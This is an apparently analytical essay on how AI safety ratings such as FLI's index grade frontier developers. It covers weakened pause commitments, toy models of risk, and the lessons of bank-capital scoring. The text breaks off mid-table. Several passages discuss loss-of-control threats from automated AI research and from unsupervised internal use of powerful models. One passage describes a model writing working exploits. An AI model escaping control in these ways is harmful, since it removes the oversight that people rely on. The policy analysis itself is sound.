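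xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened the written commitments in their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it said only that it may do so. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI doubling the speed of AI research. It removed that number and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave clear reasons, though both may be as careful in practice as before.

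Companies retreated from other commitments that conflicted with financial interests or government demand. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. These are the four highest-ranked companies in its July 2026 index, and the same four that weakened their pledges to pause. Nothing in the record suggests that they would have retreated further without the ratings, though it is possible.

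Defenders of practice ratings can reasonably reply that the public knows about xAI's change from "would" to "may" because somebody compared the two versions line by line and recorded the lost points. Ratings may be better at exposing weakened commitments than at preventing them, but exposure helps legislators decide whether voluntary promises are enough.

### Ratings and new laws

Since 2025, governments have begun to require some of what the ratings reward, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. The period before that gives a cleaner test of the ratings' effect. European obligations for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties only from a year later, and Wan and colleagues believe that the accompanying code of practice did not affect disclosure in their 2025 edition. If they are right, disclosure rose in 2024 and fell in 2025 without much legal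 pressure, so publishing the ratings was enough to increase disclosure for a year but not to sustain it.

Developers that signed the European code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't, but companies choose whether to sign, so the more open ones may have been more willing to sign. Mistral signed in full and scored 18. The code does seem to have changed the content of some documents. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, in line with the code's list.

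A government summit explains the existence of safety frameworks better than any rating does. At Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish them. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve of these companies had done so and six others, including Mistral, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the pledge, and neither had published a framework even though FLI graded both in 2025. Companies that sign pledges may be more willing to write frameworks anyway.

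California's law SB 53 then made the promise a legal requirement. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers. In December 2025, weeks before it took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose name and timing suggest it was a response to legislation. From 2026 on, a developer's grade for its framework or whistleblowing policy could improve because of the law, the rating or both.

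Ratings and laws can also work against each other. Graders reward firm, specific promises, but a law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer and word them loosely. xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their language before the California law applied, so the law cannot be the whole explanation, but it gives other companies a motive to do the same. Legislators can remove that motive by writing minimum requirements into the law, and the criteria on which every company scores near zero are an obvious place to start.

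## The case that a top-rated developer can still raise total risk

Practice ratings may lead companies to test more, disclose more and write firmer policies, as the ratings' defenders hope. Total risk from AI could still rise if the highest-scoring companies also make dangerous systems arrive sooner or push their rivals to cut corners. Some critics of Anthropic believe this has already happened, while Anthropic and its defenders think the company lowers total risk by working at the frontier. Both sides can accept every grade the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given Anthropic and still disagree about its effect on total risk.

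### What graders leave out

FLI's index has no indicator for how fast a company pushes the frontier, but two parts of it are related. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The only company leader FLI found among the signatories was the chief executive of Z.ai, which still got an F for existential safety. The other part is FLI's written grading scale for existential safety, on which an F can mean that a company "increases catastrophic-risk exposure". A panelist who thought Anthropic was doing that had grounds to fail it. But FLI gave the panel no evidence sheet on the size of any such increase, and none of its four main recommendations to Anthropic asks the company to slow down now, though the closest asks it to restore its old promise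 to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on technical safety research counts papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from AI and leaves out research aimed at making models more capable. From 2023 to May 2026, the institute counted 46 such papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. A company that published 46 safety papers while doubling the pace of its capability research would get the same count as one that published 46 and trained no new models. There is a sensible reason to leave out capability research, since companies keep much of it secret and penalizing them for publishing it would reward the secrecy. Still, the count leaves out any risk that a company's capability research adds.

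A developer can also earn credit for describing a danger that it created. FLI considers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes, and it describes Anthropic's leaders as among the most consistent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. The company's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run. In the risk assessment domain, graders consider whether and how well a company tests for such abilities, but no indicator there counts against the company for having built the model.

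Disclosure still deserves some reward, because a company that built the same model and kept quiet would leave software makers with no warning. But a grader can add points for the warning and has nowhere to subtract points for the model it warns about. FLI's staff noticed a version of this problem when they wrote that Anthropic's public warnings had sharpened while its own commitments had weakened.

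Pressure on rivals can even widen a leader's margin in the ranking. If the leader's release prompts a competitor to cut its testing from three months to one in order to catch up, the competitor's grade for risk assessment falls while the leader's stays the same. Graders assign each lapse to the company that committed it, which is fair as a judgment of conduct, but it means that harm one company causes through another lowers only the other company's grade.

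Finally, a good reputation for safety may help a company move faster. An engineer who is uneasy about AI may agree to work only for the most careful developer, and an official may trust that developer with less oversight. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped write the company's safety framework, published the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in 2026. In the discussion under it, one critic said that people had made career decisions relying on the company's promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics. It is harder to say how much FLI's ranking adds to this effect. Anthropic already had a reputation for caution when the first edition came out in December 2024, so the ranking cannot be what attracted its early staff and investors.

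### One developer in two invented worlds

In the earlier example, the careful newcomer always added to the number of developers. But a new company may take customers, researchers and money that would have gone to someone else, and in the extreme case it replaces another developer. A second invented example includes this possibility.

Give each developer a hazard, meaning how dangerous its systems would be with no safeguards, and a percentage of that hazard which its safeguards remove. The total risk, in arbitrary units, is the sum of what remains:

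total risk = sum over developers of hazard × (1 − share removed)

Without developer A, there are two rivals. Each has a hazard of 4 and safeguards that remove 25% of it, so each contributes 3 and the total risk is 6.0. Developer A's safeguards are much better and remove 60% of its hazard. In both scenarios where A exists, competition raises every developer's hazard to 5.

| World | Developers | Rivals' safeguards | Total risk | A's net effect |
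|---|---|---|---|---|
| A never exists | Two rivals at hazard 4 | 25% | 6.0 | |
| A joins the race | A and two rivals at hazard 5 | 25% | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| A displaces one rival and the other copies some of its safeguards | A and one rival at hazard 5 | 50% | 4.5 | −1.5 |

A contributes 2.0 to total risk in both worlds. The two rivals contribute 3.75 each when A joins the race, but when A displaces one of them, the remaining rival contributes only 2.5. A grader who examined A's policies, tests and safeguards would find no difference between the two worlds and would give A the same top score in both.

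In the bad case, better safeguards at A would not be enough. Even if they removed all of A's hazard, the total would be 7.5 with A and 6.0 without it. For A to break even in that case with its actual safeguards, both rivals would have to raise theirs from 25% to 60%, matching A. The good case does not depend on A holding back either, since the hazard rises to 5 there too.

### How four companies loosened their promises to pause

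Until 2026, Anthropic's best answer to the charge of racing was its promise to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. It made this promise in 2023, in the first version of its safety framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

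Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case for their own, Anthropic will delay until it can too. And if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

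Under these terms, Anthropic has not committed to delay when a less careful rival is close behind it, the situation it gave as its reason for the change. It clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and the July version of the policy still includes the competitor commitments. Karnofsky describes the commitments as a signal of intentions and expects little good or harm from them.

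People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky points out that earlier versions of its policy let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had suggested such escape clauses in 2023 because a policy that slowed only cautious developers could increase risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to do little that would interfere with its business plans.

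Three other companies also made changes. The table lists the changes at Anthropic and these three, whose wording is given as the Future of Life Institute records it.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
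| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold | A hold became something a response "may involve", then disappeared by version 3.0 (2025) |
| Meta | Stop at the critical level and do not release at the high level | Develop or deploy "with mitigations" (April 2026) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their safety frameworks months before Anthropic did, which complicates one panel reviewer's criticism that Anthropic's retreat undermined such frameworks in general. Only Meta changed its framework afterwards, six weeks later, and it could have been planning the change for some time. This sequence somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that it could not count on its competitors to stop. It also fits a reviewer's worry that once every company makes its caution depend on the others, they can all become less careful together and each have a reason for doing so.

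### The critics' argument

The critics start from a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, which is that automating AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that other threats, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, develop very quickly. Anthropic sets its warning level at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Several members of FLI's panel said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward this kind of self-improvement and "risking an irreversible loss of control". FLI's staff thought Anthropic had arguably become the leading driver of the race.

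At that warning level, Anthropic plans to take on ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the log for signs of trouble, study its models' behavior more closely, and produce reports for outside experts to review. Graders can credit these plans under safety frameworks and internal monitoring. To a critic, they are careful preparations for a level the company should not be hurrying to reach. There is also reason to doubt how well Anthropic can judge how close it is to that level. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

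Much of the anger in the critics' posts is about an older understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier itself. Early supporters came away with this impression when the founders said they needed powerful models for safety research. Critics date the change to March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as ahead of the competition. Employees have replied that staying behind was a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. One critic wrote under Karnofsky's post that he had raised this with staff repeatedly. He said they told him that the safety framework was a firm commitment he should hold the company to, whatever anyone had vaguely promised about the frontier. Version 3.0 of the framework then removed the part he cared about most.

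Some critics hold that Anthropic's founders left everyone less time to prepare by starting a rival that competed on capability, and that nothing the company has since discovered about safety makes up for it. Others grant that the research is useful but think Anthropic could have done it with models slightly behind the leading ones. They argue that a somewhat weaker model might earn nearly as much money, and that if the company couldn't survive on those terms, the world might be better off without it, because slowing the race would matter more than losing its research.

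Critics also accuse Anthropic of working to weaken AI safety bills that would have slowed all developers at once. One commenter objected that Karnofsky treats weak political will as a given, when the heads of AI companies help to create or destroy it. The commenter argued that a company forced by competition to drop its safeguards should say so as loudly as possible, and tell the public that a general pause is both possible and desirable.

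These arguments show fairly well that Anthropic let people expect more restraint than it delivered, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the company changed when dangerous systems will arrive. A company can break a promise not to advance the frontier by releasing a model that a competitor would have matched a month later. Such a breach may matter a lot for trust but hardly affect total risk.

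### The defense

Anthropic's defenders argue that AI development would have continued without it. OpenAI and Google were already building large models, and investors were eager to fund more. One early investor in Anthropic has argued that the founders could easily have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, who would have cared less about safety. Similarly, if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on advanced models, some of the work may slow a little, but the larger effect could be that the people left doing it worry less. On this view, critics greatly overvalue a short delay.

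Anthropic gave safety research as its reason for building powerful models. In 2023 it said that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some methods for supervising AI work only on large models. It acknowledged the risk that research done in the name of safety would speed up the technology. But it thought the most careful researchers would be studying the wrong systems if they stayed far behind the frontier.

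The case for the spread of good practice comes mostly from Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and speaks for himself rather than for the company. He says Anthropic's written policy got it to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. He is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort, but he takes the result as proof that a policy can change what a company does.

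He used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects slower progress, with committed employees at some companies doing something useful and other companies copying the parts they can see. Lawmakers may follow, since in his experience they find it much easier to require what developers already do. This works only if a company can adopt a safeguard and stay competitive, so he thinks Anthropic should weigh safety against business needs. If it gave business needs almost no weight, it would fall behind and its rivals would have no reason to copy it.

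Anthropic makes a related case in one of its 2026 risk reports, which lists three ways in which operating at the frontier is supposed to help: prioritizing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices feasible, and informing the world about the technology.

Karnofsky's argument against one company pausing alone is partly technical. He thought the old framework implied protecting sufficiently capable models from theft by states. Company leaders thought models could well become that capable within two years. He saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be the same. He argues that some companies not far behind would treat this as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire.

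He also doubts that stopping would work as a warning. In the present political climate, he expects it would make Anthropic look deluded. He thinks a company that is winning can more easily negotiate a general slowdown, just as the player ahead in a game can most credibly offer a draw. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he opposes promising one in advance, while nobody can yet specify those circumstances well.

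One commenter pointed out that people with a financial stake in Anthropic have reason to find such arguments convincing. That is a good reason to check the arguments, especially those that depend on private knowledge of competitors. But it doesn't make them wrong, and on several points the critics have no better evidence.

### The disputed premises

The estimates of developer A's effect depend on what its two rivals would have done without it. The example assumed they would have stayed at a hazard of 4. Suppose instead that they would have reached 5 anyway, as Anthropic's defenders believe of its competitors. The total without A is then 7.5, and every estimate of A's effect shifts by 1.5 in its favor.

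| What happens when A appears | Net effect if rivals would have stayed at 4 | Net effect if rivals would have reached 5 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A joins and nothing else changes | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| A joins and both rivals raise their safeguards to 50% | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| A displaces one rival and the other changes nothing | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| A displaces one rival and the other raises its safeguards to 50% | −1.5 | −3.0 |

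In the first row, A raises total risk even if the systems were coming anyway. "Someone else would have built it" is therefore an incomplete defense unless Anthropic also took another developer's place or improved another developer's behavior. In the second row, two people who agree about everything A did and everything its rivals copied still disagree about whether A helped.

Critics and defenders often argue about different questions about timing. It is hard to deny that others would eventually have built systems like Anthropic's, but whether they would have done so as soon depends on how much competitors were reacting to Anthropic when they set their budgets and release dates. The index includes no estimate of this.

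Safety research depends on frontier models to varying degrees. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) notes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba give outside researchers deep access to their models by letting anyone download them, so some safety research clearly doesn't require building a leading model, though other research may. FLI's paper count can't separate the two kinds, because it doesn't record which model each paper used or whether an older one would have worked. It also counts a minor paper the same as a breakthrough.

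Good practice has spread to some extent. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and by July 2026 five of the nine companies in the index had one. But many companies had pledged at the Seoul summit to write such documents, and laws now require them, so Anthropic's example is only one possible cause. The weakened pledges show that companies can also weaken their commitments together. The defense succeeds only if the practices that spread reduce risk by more than the lost time adds to it, and a framework with no promise to stop reduces risk less than the one Anthropic's rivals first saw.

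The argument about handing over the lead depends on who would receive it. The index offers a little evidence on this, and it does not especially help Anthropic. OpenAI, its nearest rival on the July 2026 grades, was not far behind overall and tied with it on existential safety. If those grades reflected the strength of each company's safeguards, replacing one leader with the other would change the total only a little. In the example, developer A's advantage was much larger. If A's safeguards removed 30% of its hazard instead of 60%, the other developer's still removed 25%, and the race still brought both to a hazard of 5, A would raise the total from 6.0 to 7.25 by displacing a rival.

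Anthropic could fairly reply that grades are a poor measure of how a company would behave with a decisive lead, and that a less careful company than OpenAI might gain the most from a pause. Its critics could reply that a pause by the leader would remove some of the pressure on everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if all the leading developers joined, which suggests they see the danger in continuing and disagree with the critics mainly about whether to pause first.

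Anthropic's own risk assessments also cannot show whether the company raises total risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of the August edition for covering both the absolute risk from the company's models and the risk they add given that other developers exist. But the added risk is the marginal risk discussed earlier, which takes the other developers as they are, so the more Anthropic has accelerated them, the smaller its own addition will look.

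## The case for weighting practices by capability and deployment scale

Weighting practice scores by capability and reach would make a rating more informative about danger than the current indices are, without requiring an estimate of how a developer affects its rivals. The same safeguard can leave very different amounts of danger. A filter that blocks nine in ten requests for help with a biological weapon leaves little danger if the model can provide only textbook information, but a good deal if the model can correct a failed experiment and hundreds of millions of people have access to it.

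### A formula for residual risk

A developer's residual risk can be split into three factors:

residual risk = hazard from capability × exposure from deployment × share of risk the safeguards leave

Hazard is again the danger a model would pose without safeguards, but exposure, the number of people and systems the model reaches, is now a separate factor. The last factor ranges from 0 for perfect safeguards to 1 for no safeguards.

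Suppose a leading developer has a hazard of 10, an exposure of 5 and safeguards that leave 40% of the risk. A lagging developer has a much weaker model, few customers and safeguards that leave 90%.

| Developer | Hazard | Exposure | Share left | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Laggard, model on its own servers | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Laggard, weights free to download | 3 | 8 | 1.0 | 24 |

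A practice-based index would rank the leader far ahead, because the leader removes 60% of its risk and the laggard removes 10%. Yet after these reductions, the leader's systems still carry more than seven times as much risk as the laggard's. To match the laggard's remaining risk of 2.7, the leader would have to remove about 95% of its own.

The order can change again if the laggard lets anyone download its model's weights. Exposure rises because people can copy the model and run it where the developer can't see them, and safeguards weaken because a user can train the model further until it stops refusing. If the safeguards fail completely, the laggard overtakes the leader in risk once its exposure passes about 6.7. Mistral argues that customers can add the controls they need, which is true of honest customers, but a hostile one will leave the controls out. The developer also can't recall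 the weights if somebody later finds a dangerous use for them.

Multiplying these numbers makes sense only if a hazard of 10 means twice the potential harm of a hazard of 5, and no benchmark measures that. A model that scores twice as high on a virology exam might be no more dangerous, or it might have become capable enough for a novice to finish a weapon with its help. If hazard rose with the square of capability, the leader's 10 would become 100 and the laggard's 3 would become 9. The leader's risk would then be 200, and the risk from the laggard with released weights would be 72, which reverses their order. The gap between the leader and the laggard that keeps its weights private is wide enough that most such changes of scale would not reverse their order, so a rater could defend that comparison more easily.

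### Multiplying by scale or raising the standard

A rating agency could publish the product, which a regulator with ten inspectors could use to decide where to send them. It would work poorly as a grade for companies, because capability and reach vary so much between developers that they outweigh differences in safeguards. If the leader doubled its effort and left only 20% of its risk, its score would halve to 10 and it would still rank behind a careless laggard. Its quickest way to a better rank would be to serve fewer customers. Some critics would welcome that, but the score would give the leader little reason to improve its safeguards.

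The alternative is to keep grading practices and demand more for the same grade as capability and reach increase. A rater could fix a tolerable level of residual risk and work out how much of the danger each developer has to remove to reach it:

required share removed = 1 − tolerable risk ÷ (hazard × exposure)

With a tolerable risk of 2, the three cases look like this:

| Developer | Must remove | Removes | Progress toward the standard |
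|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 96% | 60% | 63% |
| Laggard, model on its own servers | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Laggard, weights free to download | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The leader now comes first again, though all three developers fall short. A laggard that kept its weights private and removed 30% of its risk would beat the leader, because a 30% reduction is nearly enough for a weak model with few users. Each developer can raise its grade by improving its safeguards, and its grade falls if it trains a much stronger model without improving them. Today's indices don't lower a developer's grade in that case.

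The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly takes the opposite approach, using absolute scales to keep expectations the same "regardless of company size or geography". A developer with no safety framework gets the same F whether its model is the strongest in the world or the ninth strongest. But in its indicator on existential safety strategy, FLI writes that a company's strategy "should scale with its stated ambitions and timelines". It also wants companies to have a roadmap for defending themselves against state attackers before they build critically dangerous systems, which ties the safeguard to the capability.

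Stated ambitions are a poor standard on their own, because a company can understate them more easily than it can understate measured capability. If graders took FLI's sentence literally, a developer that called its work ordinary software would face an easier test than one that spoke openly about superintelligence, even if their models were equally strong.

The same question came up when AI Lab Watch launched in 2024. Its criteria gave developers credit for specific measures they already had in place, such as checking customers' identities. One commenter objected that these measures weren't worth adopting for the models of the day, which posed little risk. He argued that a developer should get the credit if it had a credible plan to introduce them once its models became powerful. Stein-Perlman, who ran the site, agreed in principle and added that the deployment criteria mostly didn't work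 for developers far from the frontier. He had not bothered to refine the point because he thought it would not change any company's score.

But a plan takes almost no effort to write. One participant in the same discussion would not accept plans for security at all, and thought a developer should have to demonstrate that it can protect its weights. The promises to pause support that caution, because the companies loosened them as their models approached the levels at which the promises would have applied. A scaled standard is therefore better if it requires working safeguards somewhat before the danger arrives. A lagging developer's next model may well match the leader's current one, and the developer would need to start assembling a security team before it finishes training that model.

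### Laws that set duties by computing power and revenue

The European Union's AI Act already places stricter duties on developers of larger general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers of smaller models mainly have to document them and comply with copyright law.

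The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission's criteria for designation include benchmark results and the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The Act therefore covers something like hazard and something like exposure, but does not multiply them.

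California's SB 53 uses two thresholds. A developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally.

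New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue. The version legislators passed in 2025 used $100 million in spending on training compute instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, California, New York and Illinois all require covered developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification. A company that removed a number from one of its danger thresholds, as Google DeepMind did in 2025, would now have to explain the change publicly.

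Computing power is attractive as a legal test because a developer can calculate it before training ends, while a model's abilities may take months to discover. But it is only loosely related to hazard, and the relation changes as training methods improve. Developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it once covered. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation.

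Revenue shows roughly which companies can afford compliance staff, but it tracks exposure only when users pay. Millions of people can download a free model without adding to its developer's revenue. The laggard with released weights, the most dangerous of the three invented cases, could therefore avoid the heavier duties in California and New York, as could a research company with billions in investment and nothing to sell.

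These laws also use scale only as a threshold. In California, a model trained with 10²⁸ operations brings the same duties as one trained with just over 10²⁶, so any extra precautions for the larger model have to come from the developer's framework.

### How regulators score important banks

Bank regulators have graded scale more finely for over a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, developed a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system. Banks with high scores must fund themselves with more shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

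The method gives a 20% weight to each of five categories: size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) sets out the calculation. For each indicator within a category, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of about 80 large banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200 points.

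At 130 points, a bank joins the list of globally important banks and has to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Each further 100 points moves it up a bucket, which raises the extra requirement by half a percentage point at a time to 2.5% in the fourth bucket, and then to 3.5% in the fifth. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital if its score rose from 200 to 230.

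The list of global systemically important banks published in November 2026 has 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one.

This standard scales with how much a bank's failure would hurt others. JPMorgan is in the highest occupied bucket, and would be there even if it were the best-run bank in the world. Regulators separately judge how well a bank manages its risks. An AI rating could do the same by publishing a developer's scale next to its practice grade, so readers could see that a C+ at the frontier leaves more danger than a C+ elsewhere.

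Bank regulators, however, have an advantage over AI raters because capital is a general safeguard that they can measure in euros and increase by half a percentage point. Nobody can require a developer to add 0.5% more protection against losing control of a model, so an AI standard would have to move in large steps from one kind of safeguard to another, for example from ordinary corporate security to security that could keep out a state's spies.

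Regulators also had to decide whether to measure a bank against other banks or against a fixed scale. The United States uses both methods and applies whichever gives the higher requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) shows that between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight American banks on the list rose 18% on the fixed scale but fell 3% on the relative one. The Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the fixed scale for economic growth and inflation, since a bank that grows no faster than the economy doesn't become more important.

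That reasoning does not apply to AI. If every developer's models became twice as dangerous in a year, their relative scores would stay the same. A fixed capability scale would show the increase, provided raters updated it when better methods made the old measurements misleading.

### Banks that shrink in December

Regulators took most of the data for these scores from a single day, the end of the bank's financial year. In the version that Garcia and colleagues studied, ten of the twelve indicators, which carried nearly 87% of the weight, were year-end snapshots. A bank could lower its score by shrinking for a few days and growing back in January, a practice known as window dressing.

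Garcia and colleagues looked for a year-end dip in scores in quarterly data from 166 European Union banks between 2014 and 2020. On average, the globally important banks cut their scores by nearly 20 points at year-end, and some cut them by more than 70, which is most of the width of a bucket. Without the dip, three more banks would have joined the list and ten would have landed in a higher bucket in at least one year. The researchers estimate that these 13 banks avoided more than €31 billion in capital requirements. Banks that were shorter of capital shrank more at year-end.

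Banks might shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes or customers who want cash. Naylor, Corrias and Welz tested this in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, using data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks that expected to finish just below a threshold, which had the most to gain from shrinking, with banks that were above a threshold or far from one. The two groups behaved alike before the capital requirements took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the first group cut its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices, much more sharply at year-end than the second. Naylor and colleagues attribute nearly half of the total year-end drop, about €30 trillion in the contracts' face value, to the scoring system.

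The big American banks dispute that they do this. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by their association, the Financial Services Forum, examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear and compelling case for systematic window dressing by the Forum's members. The Forum has an obvious interest in the answer, and its data begin after the requirements took effect, so it could not make the before-and-after comparison that strengthens the international study. Garcia and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that the American banks on the list cut derivatives at year-end more than other American banks did, and increasingly so after the scoring began.

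The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* reported that in 2024 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" and proposed using averages over the year. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed averages of daily or monthly figures, along with narrower buckets, so that a bank near a threshold would gain less by dropping below it. Industry groups then contested the details, asking in a joint letter, SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, for monthly instead of daily averages for derivatives.

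AI developers would have similar opportunities if scale affected their grades. A developer could delay a launch until after the cutoff date, or stop a training run just below a threshold. FLI's present method also relies on snapshots. FLI chose the companies for its Summer 2026 edition partly from a capability leaderboard dated April 11, when DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. DeepSeek released its V4 model after that date. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek timed the release around the index, and FLI had kept the company in anyway, but a scale-weighted grade would have depended on whether the model came out before or after the cutoff.

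Averaging over a year would smooth out changes in user numbers, but it would help less with capability, which can jump when a company finishes a single model. Old data would also be a problem. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), published in November, used figures from the end of 2024. An eleven-month delay matters little for a large bank, but the strongest AI model can change several times in that period.

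Bank regulators can see the dip because banks must report detailed figures every quarter. Few AI developers disclose even how much computing power they used for training, so an index that weighted practices by scale would have to estimate the weights or leave the weighting to governments, which can demand the figures.

### Defense, internal use and rivals

The formula counts every gain in capability as added danger, although the same capability can serve defense. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, helps people repair software as well as attack it. If defenders get it a few months before attackers have anything similar, they can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, including attackers using another developer's model. In that case, more exposure lowers risk, at least for a while.

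A rater could allow for this by counting only exposure to people likely to misuse a model, but someone has to judge who those people are. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, the Future of Life Institute reports. The developer and the government evidently disagreed about how dangerous the release was. The defensive argument is also stronger for software flaws, which a company can release a fix for overnight, than for pathogens, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

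A worse flaw in measuring exposure only by customers is that it leaves out internal use. A model that its developer keeps to itself would have zero exposure, and so zero residual risk, however capable it is. But the company may run thousands of copies of that model to write its code and do its research, with access to the systems meant to contain it. The risk of losing control may be highest in internal use, because companies use their strongest models internally first, when those models may have had the least testing.

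Graders have little information about the period when a model is used only inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to tell FLI how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A rating weighted by customer numbers would reward a developer for keeping its best model internal. Exposure therefore has to include the number of copies running inside the company and what they can access. California's requirement that large developers assess the risks of internal use could eventually supply some of this information.

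Finally, the weighting leaves out a developer's effects on its rivals, and capability is a poor proxy for them. A company that matches the leader's model a month later gets almost the same weight as the leader, even if it has not sped up any of its rivals. A company that publishes a faster training method without building a large model gets almost no weight, though the method could speed up others.

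## The case for rating impact directly, and what it would have to measure

An impact-oriented rating would try to score a developer's net effect on risk, including its effect on rivals. Scores based on a developer's practices leave out that effect on rivals, even when raters weight the scores by scale. The case for rating impact starts with how people use ratings. An engineer may choose Anthropic over OpenAI because Anthropic leads a safety ranking, a foundation may buy its shares for the same reason, and an official may invite the company to help draft a law. All of them hope to make AI less dangerous, and the company's good whistleblower policy doesn't help them much if the company makes AI more dangerous overall.

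Supporters of such a rating can admit that it would be rough, but argue that a rough estimate of a developer's effect on risk is more useful to someone who wants to know that effect than an exact measure of something else. They can also point out that Anthropic defends its work at the frontier by arguing that the world would be worse off if it held back. That is a claim about impact, and a rater who examines only the company's conduct doesn't test it.

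### Five quantities and who holds the data

A rater would need to know five things about a developer.

| Quantity | Best available indicator | Who holds the data | Uncertainty |
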